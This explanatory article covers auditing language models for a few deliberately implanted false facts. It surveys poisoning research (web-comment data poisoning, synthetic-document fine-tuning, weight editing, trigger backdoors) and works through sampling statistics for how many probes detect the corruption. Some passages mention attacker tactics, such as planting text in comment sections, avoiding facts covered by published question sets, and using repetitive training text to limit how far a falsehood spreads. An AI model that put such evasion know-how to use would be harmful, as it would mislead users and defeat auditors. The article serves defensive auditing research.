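# How many probes it takes to detect sparse knowledge corruption in a model

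## What is sparse knowledge corruption, and what does an audit for it involve?

Sparse knowledge corruption means that a language model contains a few deliberately implanted false facts among a very large number of true ones. The model answers nearly every question as well as it otherwise would, but it gives the implanted wrong answer on a handful of points, such as the maximum dose of one drug or the terms of one treaty. An auditor tries to expose at least one of these false facts by asking the model questions and checking its answers against a trusted source. Each question, together with its checked answer, is a probe. Probes take time and cost money, so the auditor needs to know how many are required.

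### Corrupted facts, ordinary errors and backdoors

A corrupted fact is a specific false claim that someone caused the model to assert as true. An ordinary error is a wrong answer that nobody implanted, such as one the model gives because it never learned the fact or mixes up two similar names. The two can look identical in the model's output, and an auditor rarely gets to see the part of the model's history that distinguishes them.

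General unreliability, by contrast, is a high rate of ordinary errors across a whole subject. Benchmarks (standard exams for models) detect it easily, since a few hundred questions give a fair estimate of an error rate, but they can barely detect a handful of planted claims. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that were accurate except for one altered date, place or name, repeated consistently. After 200 such documents, errors on the altered points rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known topics and 53.6 for obscure ones, while benchmark scores fell by less than 2%. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, made a tighter comparison by training one copy of a model on false capital cities and another on the true ones, with everything else matched. On 14,042 benchmark questions, the copy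 trained on false capitals scored 0.31 points lower than the other, a gap within sampling noise.

How finely an auditor divides a claim can affect which false answers the audit catches. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over allegedly lighting fires on purpose. The trained models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. An auditor who checked only for that number would have missed the other eight false answers.

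A backdoor is a bad behavior that appears only under a particular condition, usually a trigger phrase in the prompt. A corrupted fact needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about it may get the false answer. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes four attacks, three of which used a trigger. The fourth, belief manipulation, changed the model's answers for every user, for instance on whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) classifies such cases under the "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker leaves the prompt unchanged.

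The distinction matters to an auditor because a plain question can reveal a corrupted fact, and the difficulty is picking the right question out of many. With a backdoor, the auditor can ask about the right subject and still see nothing wrong. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) recovered planted triggers by trying some 24,000 candidate strings on about 150 prompts each, or about 3.6 million prompts for one model, and they had put the true trigger among the candidates. For auditing purposes, a false fact that surfaces only after a trigger phrase is a backdoor, and plain questioning will miss it.

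### How false facts get in

More people can corrupt a model through its training data than by any other route, because developers collect much of that data from the web, where strangers can post text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) detected comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. They simulated planting text in the comment sections and followed it through the extraction and filtering that developers apply. They estimate that an attacker could get planted text into the final training set on about 0.13% of pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one large open training set. Attackers get another opening when developers update finished models on newly collected text.

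Fine-tuning on synthetic documents requires access to the model itself. A second language model writes news articles, textbook passages and commentary that take the false claim for granted, and whoever is implanting the claim then trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary web text. Safety researchers use this method to build test models whose false facts they know exactly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used 10,000 documents per fact in its standard runs, though nothing suggests that this is a minimum.

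In direct editing, the editor locates the weights that store a particular association and overwrites them, without any training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that facts implanted this way mostly failed to carry over into related tasks, whereas facts implanted by training on synthetic documents often carried over. An edit that doesn't carry over still counts as corruption if the model gives the false answer when asked. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that researchers habitually share trained models and that clinical teams build on them. Edited weights can reach users the same way.

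### How little material can suffice

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a simulated attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, the lead researchers' institution, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm, and common open benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions. These results concern harmful text across medical prompts and don't show how many separate claims had changed, which an auditor would want to know.

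In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to poison a larger model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. At every size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the estimate by Graf and colleagues is right, an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 web pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training text.

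But Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, not facts. Their main attack made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The figure of 250 may not apply to false claims, for two reasons.

Planted behavior can fade during the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that after this training, a trigger fired on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, but on at most 1.4% when 0.01% or less was poisoned. Graf and colleagues saw a similar decline in planted brand preferences. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.001% of the text raised preference for the favored brand by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it.

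The other reason is that a well-known fact is stated correctly many times in the training data, and those statements compete with the false ones, whereas an arbitrary trigger phrase has little competition. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the mix of true and false statements about the same facts. Models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the statements were false, and 27–33% of the time when half were. Peng and colleagues instead diluted their altered documents with up to 99 times as much general text, and the damage persisted. Together, these results suggest that true statements of a fact protect it a good deal, while unrelated text protects it little. It is therefore plausible that a small, near-constant dose of false statements would corrupt an obscure fact, but doubtful that it would corrupt a famous one.

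### The audit as a procedure

An audit starts with a fact list, which statisticians call a sampling frame. The auditor draws probes from this list, and each fact on it has an answer from a trusted source. The auditor then needs a rule for choosing probes. They can simply draw facts at random, or they can favor dangerous topics or follow up on earlier answers.

The next step is to grade the responses, which takes more than checking for a right or wrong answer. Tian and Rizoiu could not just search each response for the planted capital, because one response can name both the true capital and the planted one. They sorted answers into six classes, including abstentions and answers that contradict themselves, and two human annotators agreed on 656 of 660. In the experiments by Churina and colleagues, typically a quarter to a third of outputs matched neither the true answer nor the planted one.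 Both teams knew which falsehood to look for, whereas an auditor can see only that an answer differs from the trusted source.

Finally, the auditor reports corruption if a suspicious answer still looks corrupted after further checks. If the probes run out first, the auditor reports how much corruption could still be present.

This is what Tian and Rizoiu call an answer-level audit, and its result applies only to the model's answers. In eight models, after 1,000 false statements per fact, the planted capital beat the true one in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. The same models then supplied yes-or-no answers for a guessing game about capitals, in which the planted city won between 2.7% and 21.3% of rounds. Conversely, for some facts that passed the direct test, the game still shifted toward the planted city.

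Detection means establishing that at least one fact is corrupted, while identification means finding out which facts are. When each probe tests one fact, a confirmed hit detects corruption and identifies that fact. It doesn't reveal the other corrupted facts, and finding them all by direct questioning requires testing every fact on the list. When a single query tests a group of facts together, called a pool, a bad result shows that something in the pool is wrong but doesn't identify what.

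Auditors also differ in what they can see. With black-box access the auditor reads the model's text and nothing more. Access to probabilities allows a finer measurement. Churina and colleagues score a question *x* by the difference

ΔLL = log p(true answer | *x*) − log p(false answer | *x*),

which is positive when the model favors the truth. The size of the gap carries information that the text hides. In the smallest model that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false capitals, some facts still passed the direct test, but the true answer's lead on them had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 (in natural-log units per token). The catch is that the formula needs a candidate falsehood, so an auditor would have to guess one.

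An auditor with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. Some auditors may have a reference model, a trusted earlier or parallel version to compare the audited model with. Hughes and colleagues consider that unrealistic in many cases, and give their auditor the weights but no reference model or training data.

### Ten corrupted facts in 100,000

Suppose an auditor has a list of 100,000 checkable facts, someone has corrupted a model's knowledge of 10 of them, and the auditor wants a 95% chance of detecting the corruption. If the auditor ran the same audit on 100 models with 10 corrupted facts each, it should detect corruption in about 95 of the models. Five quantities describe the situation.

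| Quantity | Meaning | Simplest case |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the fact list that is corrupted | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Sensitivity | Chance that a probe aimed at a corrupted fact shows the corruption | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | Chance that a probe aimed at an uncorrupted fact looks like a corruption | 0% |
| Coverage | Chance that a given corrupted fact is on the list at all | 100% |
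| Probe budget | Number of probes the auditor can afford | To be worked out |

Detecting sparse corruption is hard even in the simplest case, where the assumptions about sensitivity, false alarms and coverage favor the auditor. A thousand random probes, a respectable size for a benchmark, would hit an average of 0.1 corrupted facts.

"Sparse" here means a fixed count of ten corrupted facts, not a fixed 0.01% of the list, because the number of claims an attacker plants doesn't depend on how many facts an auditor lists. If the auditor extends the list to a million facts, the same ten corruptions are now 1 in 100,000, and random probing needs about ten times as many probes. Under a fixed percentage, the longer list would hold 100 corrupted facts and the number of probes needed would hardly change. A percentage is the better model for some accidents, such as a careless data supplier who garbles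 a steady share of everything. For deliberate tampering, a small count seems more realistic, because each extra claim requires more documents from the attacker and gives an auditor one more thing to find. Ten may even be a low estimate, since Peng and colleagues found that damage spreads from an altered fact to related concepts, which could leave more than ten wrong entries on the list.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by implanting ten false facts, giving an auditor a long list and counting the questions. An estimate therefore has to combine measurements on implanted facts with statistical methods from other problems. Acceptance sampling, which was developed in factories, sets how many items an inspector should draw from a batch before passing or rejecting it. Group testing, which began with pooled blood samples, finds a few positives among many subjects by testing them in groups.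 Sparse-signal detection determines when it is possible to detect a few slightly shifted measurements scattered among many noisy ones.

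## How many random probes find at least one corrupted fact?

An auditor who draws facts at random from the list of 100,000, without repeats, needs 25,886 probes, just over a quarter of the list, for a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the 10 corrupted facts.

This count assumes perfect sensitivity, no false alarms and full coverage. It also assumes that each query tests one fact, and that the auditor picks the facts before seeing any answers, doesn't know which ones an attacker would prefer, and sees only the model's answers. Imperfect sensitivity, ordinary errors and gaps in coverage raise the count. Pooled queries, better-informed choices, a reference model or access to the model's internals may lower it.

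### The chance of missing them all

It is easier to calculate the chance of failure than the chance of success. Let N be the number of facts on the list, d the number of corrupted ones and n the number of probes. The first probe misses with probability (N − d)/N. If it does, N − 1 facts remain, of which N − d − 1 are sound, so the second probe misses with probability (N − d − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying these chances over all n probes gives

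P(miss all) = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

The hypergeometric formula gives the probability that random probes, each testing a different fact, miss every corrupted one. On a list of ten facts with two corrupted, three probes miss both with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%.

With tens of thousands of probes the product has tens of thousands of factors, but there is a shorter route to the same number. Suppose the auditor has already chosen the n facts to probe, and ask where the corrupted facts lie. For the audit to fail, all d of them must be among the N − n facts that the auditor left alone:

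P(miss all) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1).

On the ten-fact list, this product is 7/10 × 6/9, again about 47%. In the running example, it has only ten factors, each very close to the share of the list that the auditor doesn't probe. If that share is 74.1%, the product is 5%.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, wanted a version that election officials could work out on a pocket calculator when deciding how many precincts to recount by hand. If β is the chance of a miss that the auditor will accept, their formula is

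n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/d)).

The first bracket is the average of the denominators N, N − 1, and so on down to N − d + 1. The formula never gives too small a sample, and at 95% detection it exceeds the exact answer by at most 1.5 before rounding. For ten corrupted facts, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.74113, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.25887. Multiplying by the first bracket, 99,995.5, gives 25,885.4, so the auditor needs 25,886 probes.

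A simpler formula applies if the auditor draws with replacement, meaning that the same fact can come up again. Each probe then misses with the same probability, 1 − p, where p is the prevalence. All n miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to β gives the binomial form

n = ln β / ln(1 − p).

When p = 0.0001, the required number of probes is 29,956. Because they are drawn with replacement, they cover only about 25,886 different facts, and the other 4,070 or so are wasted on repeats.

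The binomial form also gives a simple approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p, or 30,000 here. An auditor who wants to be 95% sure of seeing at least one corrupted fact therefore needs to draw enough facts to expect three corrupted ones. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, corrected this rule for repeated draws and arrived at N(1 − e^(−3/d)), which gives 25,918.

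### How the count changes with the number of corrupted facts

The table applies these formulas to a list of 100,000 facts.

| Corrupted facts | Prevalence | Probes for 95%, no repeats | Probes for 95%, repeats allowed | Probes for 99%, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 | 299,572 | 99,000 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,886 | 29,956 | 36,903 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,950 | 2,995 | 4,499 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 298 | 299 | 458 |

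Border inspectors use the same arithmetic to look for pests in plant shipments. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (IPPC, 2016), the international standard, lists sample sizes of 298 and 2,950 for shipments of 100,000 units. It also lists 29,956 for a shipment with 0.1% of units infested and an inspector who notices one in ten of the infested units they check, because each inspected unit then has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the infestation.

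Large-scale tampering is easy to detect. If someone has corrupted 1,000 facts, about 300 probes will probably expose it, and one person could run them in an afternoon or two. Detecting ten corrupted facts is a substantial project, and to detect a single one, the auditor may as well check the whole list.

The number of probes and the number of corrupted facts are interchangeable in the hypergeometric formula, so the table can also be read with the two swapped. Since 298 probes are enough to find at least one of 1,000 corrupted facts, 1,000 probes are enough to find at least one of 298.

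Accepting less certainty reduces the number of probes, but the audit is still large. A 50% chance of detection takes 6,697 probes, and a 90% chance takes 20,567. Going from 95% to 99% takes another 11,017 probes, because those last few percent are the cases in which an already large sample misses all ten corrupted facts.

Which row applies depends on the attacker. Aslam and colleagues assume one who corrupts as few items as the goal allows. In an election, the margin of victory sets that minimum. Suppose the winner leads by 1% in a county with 400 precincts of equal size, and the attacker wouldn't risk changing more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. Each tampered precinct can then shift the gap between the candidates by at most 40% of its votes, so the attacker must tamper with at least ten precincts to change the winner, and officials need to recount 103.

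No such minimum exists for a language model. An attacker may want to plant only one false drug dose, and random probing is nearly useless against that. The choice of ten corrupted facts in the running example is therefore a judgment about what an attacker would do. With five corrupted facts instead of ten, the number of probes needed rises from 25,886 to 45,072.

### Why the length of the list sometimes matters

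A longer list requires more probes if the number of corrupted facts is fixed, but the increase is much smaller if the percentage is fixed. The table gives figures for both cases.

| Facts on the list | Probes for 95% with 10 corrupted facts | Probes for 95% with 1 in 10,000 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,588 | 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 25,886 | 25,886 |
| 1,000,000 | 258,865 | 29,512 |

If the percentage of corrupted facts is fixed, each probe has the same chance of finding one however long the list is. Aslam and colleagues compare this to well-mixed sand with a few black grains, where a handful is enough to find one whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. A short list needs somewhat fewer probes because each miss removes an uncorrupted fact, so corrupted facts make up a slightly larger share of those left. This effect shrinks as the list grows, and the number of probes needed levels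 off at 29,956.

If the number of corrupted items stays fixed, the auditor has to check about 26% of the list, whether it contains 400 precincts or a million facts.

IPPC warns inspectors against checking a fixed share of every shipment. If a tenth of the units are infested, a 2% sample catches the problem 19% of the time in a shipment of 100 and 99.8% of the time in a shipment of 3,000. The opposite advice applies when the number of corrupted facts is fixed, because checking a fixed share then gives the same protection on a list of any length. An auditor who reuses a standard set of 3,000 random questions on ever-larger lists will look consistent but become steadily less likely to find any corruption.

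Padding the list with facts nobody would bother to corrupt therefore increases the number of probes needed. Shortening the list helps only if the corrupted facts stay on it. An auditor who removes half of the list at random will, on average, remove five of the ten corrupted facts too. Finding one of the remaining five among 50,000 takes 22,536 probes, not many fewer than the full list requires.

### Why the draw has to be random

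The auditor picks facts at random, so the 95% chance of detection holds however the attacker arranges the corrupted facts, as long as the attacker can't predict which facts the auditor will pick. A published question set fails that condition, since an attacker can avoid corrupting the facts it covers.

The auditor must also draw facts individually rather than in groups. Suppose the 100,000 facts cover 1,000 topics with 100 facts each, and all ten corrupted facts concern the same topic. If the auditor draws 26,000 individual facts at random, the chance of finding at least one corrupted fact is 95.1%. If the auditor instead picks 260 topics at random and checks every fact in them, the chance falls to 26%, because the audit finds corrupted facts only if their topic is among the 260.

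Drawing 26 facts from every topic has a 95.9% chance of finding at least one corrupted fact, slightly better than a plain random draw. This is stratified sampling, which IPPC recommends wherever inspectors can manage it. It takes no extra work if the list already has topic labels.

IPPC also allows inspectors to target the units most likely to be infested, such as the damp end of a timber shipment. This can find pests faster, but the inspector can't then say how likely the search was to succeed. The same limitation applies to an auditor who chooses probes on a hunch.

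### Acceptance sampling

Acceptance sampling comes from telephone manufacturing. Harold Dodge worked in quality assurance at Bell Laboratories from 1917 to 1958, according to the American Society for Quality. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) set out to find how much inspection to do at the lowest cost. The exact formula for a finite batch was too laborious for the large tables they needed, so they used an approximation that swaps the roles of the sample and the defects, much like the shortcut above.

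The terms used in acceptance sampling apply to an audit with little change. A lot is a collection of items from a common source that an inspector accepts or rejects as a whole. In an audit, the lot is one model version's answers to the fact list, so a retrained model is a new lot. A sampling plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c, the largest number of defects the sample can contain for the lot to pass.

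Any sampling plan can lead to two kinds of error. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot that is bad enough to reject, which corresponds to β, the chance of passing a corrupted model. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot of acceptable quality, which here means flagging a clean model as corrupted.

An operating-characteristic curve plots a plan's chance of acceptance against the share of defects. Under the plan of 25,886 probes with no hits allowed, a clean model always passes. A model with one corrupted fact passes 74% of the time, with two 55%, with five 22%, with ten 5% and with twenty 0.25%. An auditor who reports only the 95% detection rate is describing the case of ten corrupted facts, and the plan is much less likely to detect corruption when there are fewer.

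Acceptance sampling needs fewer checks than estimating an error rate because it only decides whether a batch is good enough. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied it to human labels in machine-learning datasets in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, and found that it took up to 50% fewer checks for the same statistical guarantees. They also caution against using the binomial form when the sample exceeds a tenth of the batch. The running example is well past that limit, and the binomial form overstates the number of probes needed by 16%.

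### Why one hit should be enough

Factories usually tolerate some defects. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives the example of a lot of 1,000 pieces in which 3% defective is the limit and 0.45% is normal. Inspecting 75 pieces and allowing no defects gives the same protection against a bad lot as inspecting 170 and allowing two. But the first plan fails 28.7% of normal lots, and the inspector must then examine every remaining piece in each failed lot. On average, the inspector examines 340 pieces per lot with the smaller sample and 205 with the larger one.

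That argument for leniency assumes that some defects are normal, but implanted facts have no harmless background rate. One confirmed case proves that somebody tampered with the model. If the probes are perfect, a clean model produces no hits, so an acceptance number of zero carries no producer's risk. It also needs the smallest sample. Plant inspectors commonly use zero for quarantine pests, because a single insect is reason enough to act. Chirico (2018) describes a new aerospace standard, AS9138, whose sampling plans also allow no defects and are presented as putting the consumer's risk ahead of the producer's.

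The factory argument regains some of its force once ordinary errors can pass for implanted ones, and a cautious auditor might then want two hits before reporting anything. This amounts to an acceptance number of 1. The audit now fails if the sample contains no corrupted facts or exactly one, so the binomial condition becomes

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = β.

In the running example, getting at least two hits takes 47,437 probes, 58% more than the 29,956 needed for one. Without repeats, the count rises from 25,886 to about 39,400. Müller (2019), in *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, found a similar increase for European checks on measuring instruments, where allowing one defect raises the sample from 42 instruments to 66.

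Under a two-hit rule, an auditor would also clear a model with one corrupted fact, even after probing all 100,000 facts. Müller points out that a lot is certain to pass if it has no more defects than the acceptance number, which is one here.

If an auditor doubts a single hit, it is better to examine that hit more closely than to search for a second one. The auditor can rephrase the question, consult a second trusted source and probe related facts. This follow-up takes a few dozen questions, while a second hit would require about 13,500 more random probes.

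### Splitting the sample in two

Dodge and Romig's 1941 tables also cover double sampling, in which the inspector accepts the lot if the first sample has few defects and rejects it if there are many. If the number falls in between, the inspector draws a second sample and decides on the combined total. Over the most useful part of their tables, this generally reduced the average amount of inspection by more than 10%, and in some cases by half.

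With an acceptance number of zero, a single corrupted fact fails the model. If the first sample is clean but too small to give 95% detection, the auditor has to keep adding probes until it is large enough. The auditor can split the 25,886 probes into any number of rounds, but clearing a model still takes all of them.

Auditing a corrupted model usually takes fewer probes than clearing a clean one, because the auditor can stop at the first hit. With ten corrupted facts on the list, an auditor who asks the probes in random order and stops at the first hit or after 25,886 probes will ask about 8,750 on average, compared with the full 25,886 for a model with no corrupted facts.

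Two-stage plans make more sense when a hit is only grounds for suspicion. In ISO's (2022) plans for financial and process audits, the auditor accepts if the first sample is clean, rejects if it has many faults, and draws a second sample if the result falls in between. An auditor of a model could likewise draw a second sample when answers look wrong but may be innocent mistakes. The first sample would still need all 25,886 probes for a clean result to justify acceptance at the 95% standard.

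## How reliably does one probe reveal an implanted fact?

A question that asks directly about a firmly implanted fact usually exposes it, but a question that uses the fact as only one step in a longer task often doesn't. The count of 25,886 probes for the running example assumed that every probe aimed at a corrupted fact reveals it. If only 80% do, the auditor needs about 32,400.

### The formula for an imperfect probe

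Let s be the sensitivity. A random probe lands on a corrupted fact with probability p and then draws out the false answer with probability s, so it succeeds with probability s·p. Putting s·p in place of p in the binomial form gives

n = ln β / ln(1 − s·p).

If a model has ten corrupted facts, probes that reveal a corrupted fact 80% of the time detect the corruption about as well as perfect probes would if it had eight. In the running example, the formula gives 37,446 probes if the same fact can be probed more than once.

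Without repeats, a corrupted fact escapes if the auditor never draws it, or draws it and gets the right answer anyway. That happens with probability 1 − s·n/N. All d corrupted facts escape with probability of about (1 − s·n/N)^d, which leads to

n ≈ (N/s) × (1 − β^(1/d)).

With ten corrupted facts, 95% detection requires 25,887 / s probes, where s is the sensitivity of a single probe. That is about 32,400 probes at a sensitivity of 0.8 and about 51,800 at 0.5. Below a sensitivity of roughly 0.26, the required number exceeds the number of facts on the list, so asking about every fact once gives less than a 95% chance of detecting the corruption. At a sensitivity of 0.2, that chance is 89%.

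Veterinary researchers solved this problem for surveys that try to show a region is free of a disease with a test that misses some infected animals. Most earlier surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, according to *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998). The paper's method handles imperfect tests and small populations, and *FreeCalc*, an online calculator from the animal-health company AusVet, still uses it. AusVet's guide *Important formulae for surveillance* gives the chance of finding an infected herd as 1 − (1 − SeU × P*)^n, which rearranges to the first formula above.

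APHIS, the US agency for animal and plant health, warns in its guidance that follow-up tests to weed out false positives make the whole procedure less sensitive, and that the sample size has to allow for this. The guidance cites Cannon's 2001 paper on designing surveys around an imperfect test. The same applies to an audit of a model. If the first question exposes 80% of the corrupted facts it targets, and the follow-up confirms 90% of those, then s is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the auditor needs about 36,000 probes.

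### How firmly models hold implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues tested how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training, a property they call belief depth. They used 24 false facts of varying plausibility. The most plausible were invented events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The rest, in decreasing order of plausibility, were false events from before that date (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour), subtle technical falsehoods (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), and egregious ones (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

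The researchers implanted these facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, usually one at a time, by three methods:

- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- **Weight editing.** They split the story around each fact into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the weights with an editing method called AlphaEdit.
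- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported the false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

One test of generality used tasks in which the false fact mattered only indirectly. Models implanted with the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F were asked to write smart-oven code, draft safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and fine-tuned models generally used the false fact, though less so when it was egregious, while weight-edited models mostly did not.

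In the robustness tests, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text built on the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false answer, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious facts. Giving a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model up to 1,200 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning made almost no difference.

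Finally, they trained simple classifiers to separate true from false statements using the model's internal activity. Researchers also call these classifiers probes, but they are not questions. A standard classifier labeled most of the falsehoods implanted by prompting or fine-tuning as true. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a classifier on some of them. It recognized most of the other implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the invented events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Only an auditor with access to the model's internals could use such a classifier.

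An auditor who asks questions can find a deeply implanted fact more easily than a shallow one, because the model keeps giving the false answer when the question is reworded and even when the answer is openly challenged. A shallow fact may not appear when the auditor asks, but it will then also deceive fewer users, provided they ask in the same way as the auditor.

The published scores still overstate sensitivity because they exclude replies that a judging model found ambiguous. They also exclude refusals, and the fine-tuned model declined to answer 20% of the time when asked open questions about the invented events from after the cutoff. Sensitivity on those questions would be at most 0.8, even if every remaining answer were false.

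### Sensitivity by question format

The table converts measurements on implanted facts into sensitivities, then into the number of facts an auditor would have to probe in the running example.

| Question format | Measurement | Sensitivity | Probes for 95%, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between the true and the planted answer | Tian and Rizoiu: planted capital won 95.8–100% of comparisons | 0.96–1.00 | 25,900–27,000 |
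| Direct question | Peng and colleagues: errors rose by 34.9 points on well-known topics and 53.6 on obscure ones | 0.35–0.54 | 48,300–74,200 |
| Open-ended question | Slocum and colleagues: 80% false answers on one egregious fact, 50% when the training documents were less varied | 0.50–0.80 | 32,400–51,800 |
| Multi-step task | Tian and Rizoiu: planted capital won 2.7–21.3% of rounds in a guessing game | 0.03–0.21 | More than one pass through the list |

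These figures are rough, and the rows differ in the number of training documents as well as the question format. Peng and colleagues trained on only 200 altered documents per topic, whereas Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands and found that false answers typically emerge between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. But the first and last rows come from the same models, so the large gap between them reflects the question format.

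To use multiple choice, an auditor would have to guess the planted answer and offer it as an option, which makes the format less practical than its results in the table suggest. If a question has 20 plausible wrong answers and the auditor offers three of them alongside the true one, the planted answer is among the options only 15% of the time. When the planted answer is missing, a corrupted model may well pick the true one. A short direct question avoids this problem because the model supplies the answer itself. It is probably the best default for an auditor with a long list of facts to check, and it is easier to grade than an essay.

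Sensitivity also depends on how plausible the claim is. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to each false answer before any implanting. On most of their tests, this probability explained close to 60% of the variation in how well fine-tuning implanted the claims. Implausible claims are harder to implant, and an auditor's question is less likely to reveal them.

An auditor could measure s directly by implanting known false facts in a copy of the model and asking about them, but the estimate depends on how well the implanting worked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on synthetic documents sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially when the claim is implausible. Models trained to have hidden behaviors, which researchers use to test auditing methods, have a similar weakness. In 2026, most of seven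 publicly available families of such models showed only limited evidence of holding the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Their developers had generally checked that the intended behavior appeared, but not that the model held a consistent belief behind it.

Those models were not built to carry false facts, so the finding applies only loosely here. But an auditor who trains a copy on question-and-answer pairs and then tests it with similar questions would make the same mistake and overestimate s. Measuring each format separately is safer. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which adapts the tests from *Believe It or Not*, scores direct questions separately from related tasks and from challenges to the belief.

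### When one false fact changes many answers

So far, each corrupted fact has been a single entry on the list. A false fact is easier to detect if it also changes the answers to related questions. Suppose each of the ten false facts corrupts 50 answers, so that the model gets 500 of the 100,000 listed questions wrong. About 600 perfect probes are then enough for 95% detection, or about 750 at a sensitivity of 0.8. These numbers hold even though the 500 questions form ten clusters, as long as the auditor draws questions individually.

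If an edit changes a football player's team in the model, the player's league may have to change too, but the player's nationality should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls a related change that should follow from the edit a positive ripple effect, and unintended damage to other facts a negative one. Either kind gives the auditor more wrong answers to find.

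Editing a fact in a model changes only some of the answers that logically depend on it. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that weight-editing methods scored below 50% on RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with questions on related facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that generate text by filling in masked words and found scores of 0.33 and 0.50 on logically related questions, based on only nine and eight edits respectively.

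When a false fact is implanted by fine-tuning, how far it spreads depends on the training text. Slocum and colleagues compared 40,000 paraphrases of one description with 40,000 varied documents. Both sets worked about equally well on direct questions, but the varied documents spread the false fact much further into related tasks. An attacker who wants fewer questions to reveal the fact could therefore use repetitive text. Model size may matter too. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model shifted on related claims, as expected, but also on unrelated control claims, while an 8-billion-parameter model shifted less on the controls and didn't always shift on the related claims. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that the effect of training on political conversations faded as questions moved further from the original topics.

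Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They built a network of 432,562 facts, linking any two that share a person, place or thing, and fine-tuned four models on false replacements such as Lyon as the capital of France. They then retested facts up to five links away that the models had previously answered correctly. Across about 139,000 pairs of a changed fact and a connected one, the models now got the connected fact wrong roughly 36% of the time. Facts with widely referenced answers, such as a famous city, became wrong more often than facts with obscure answers.

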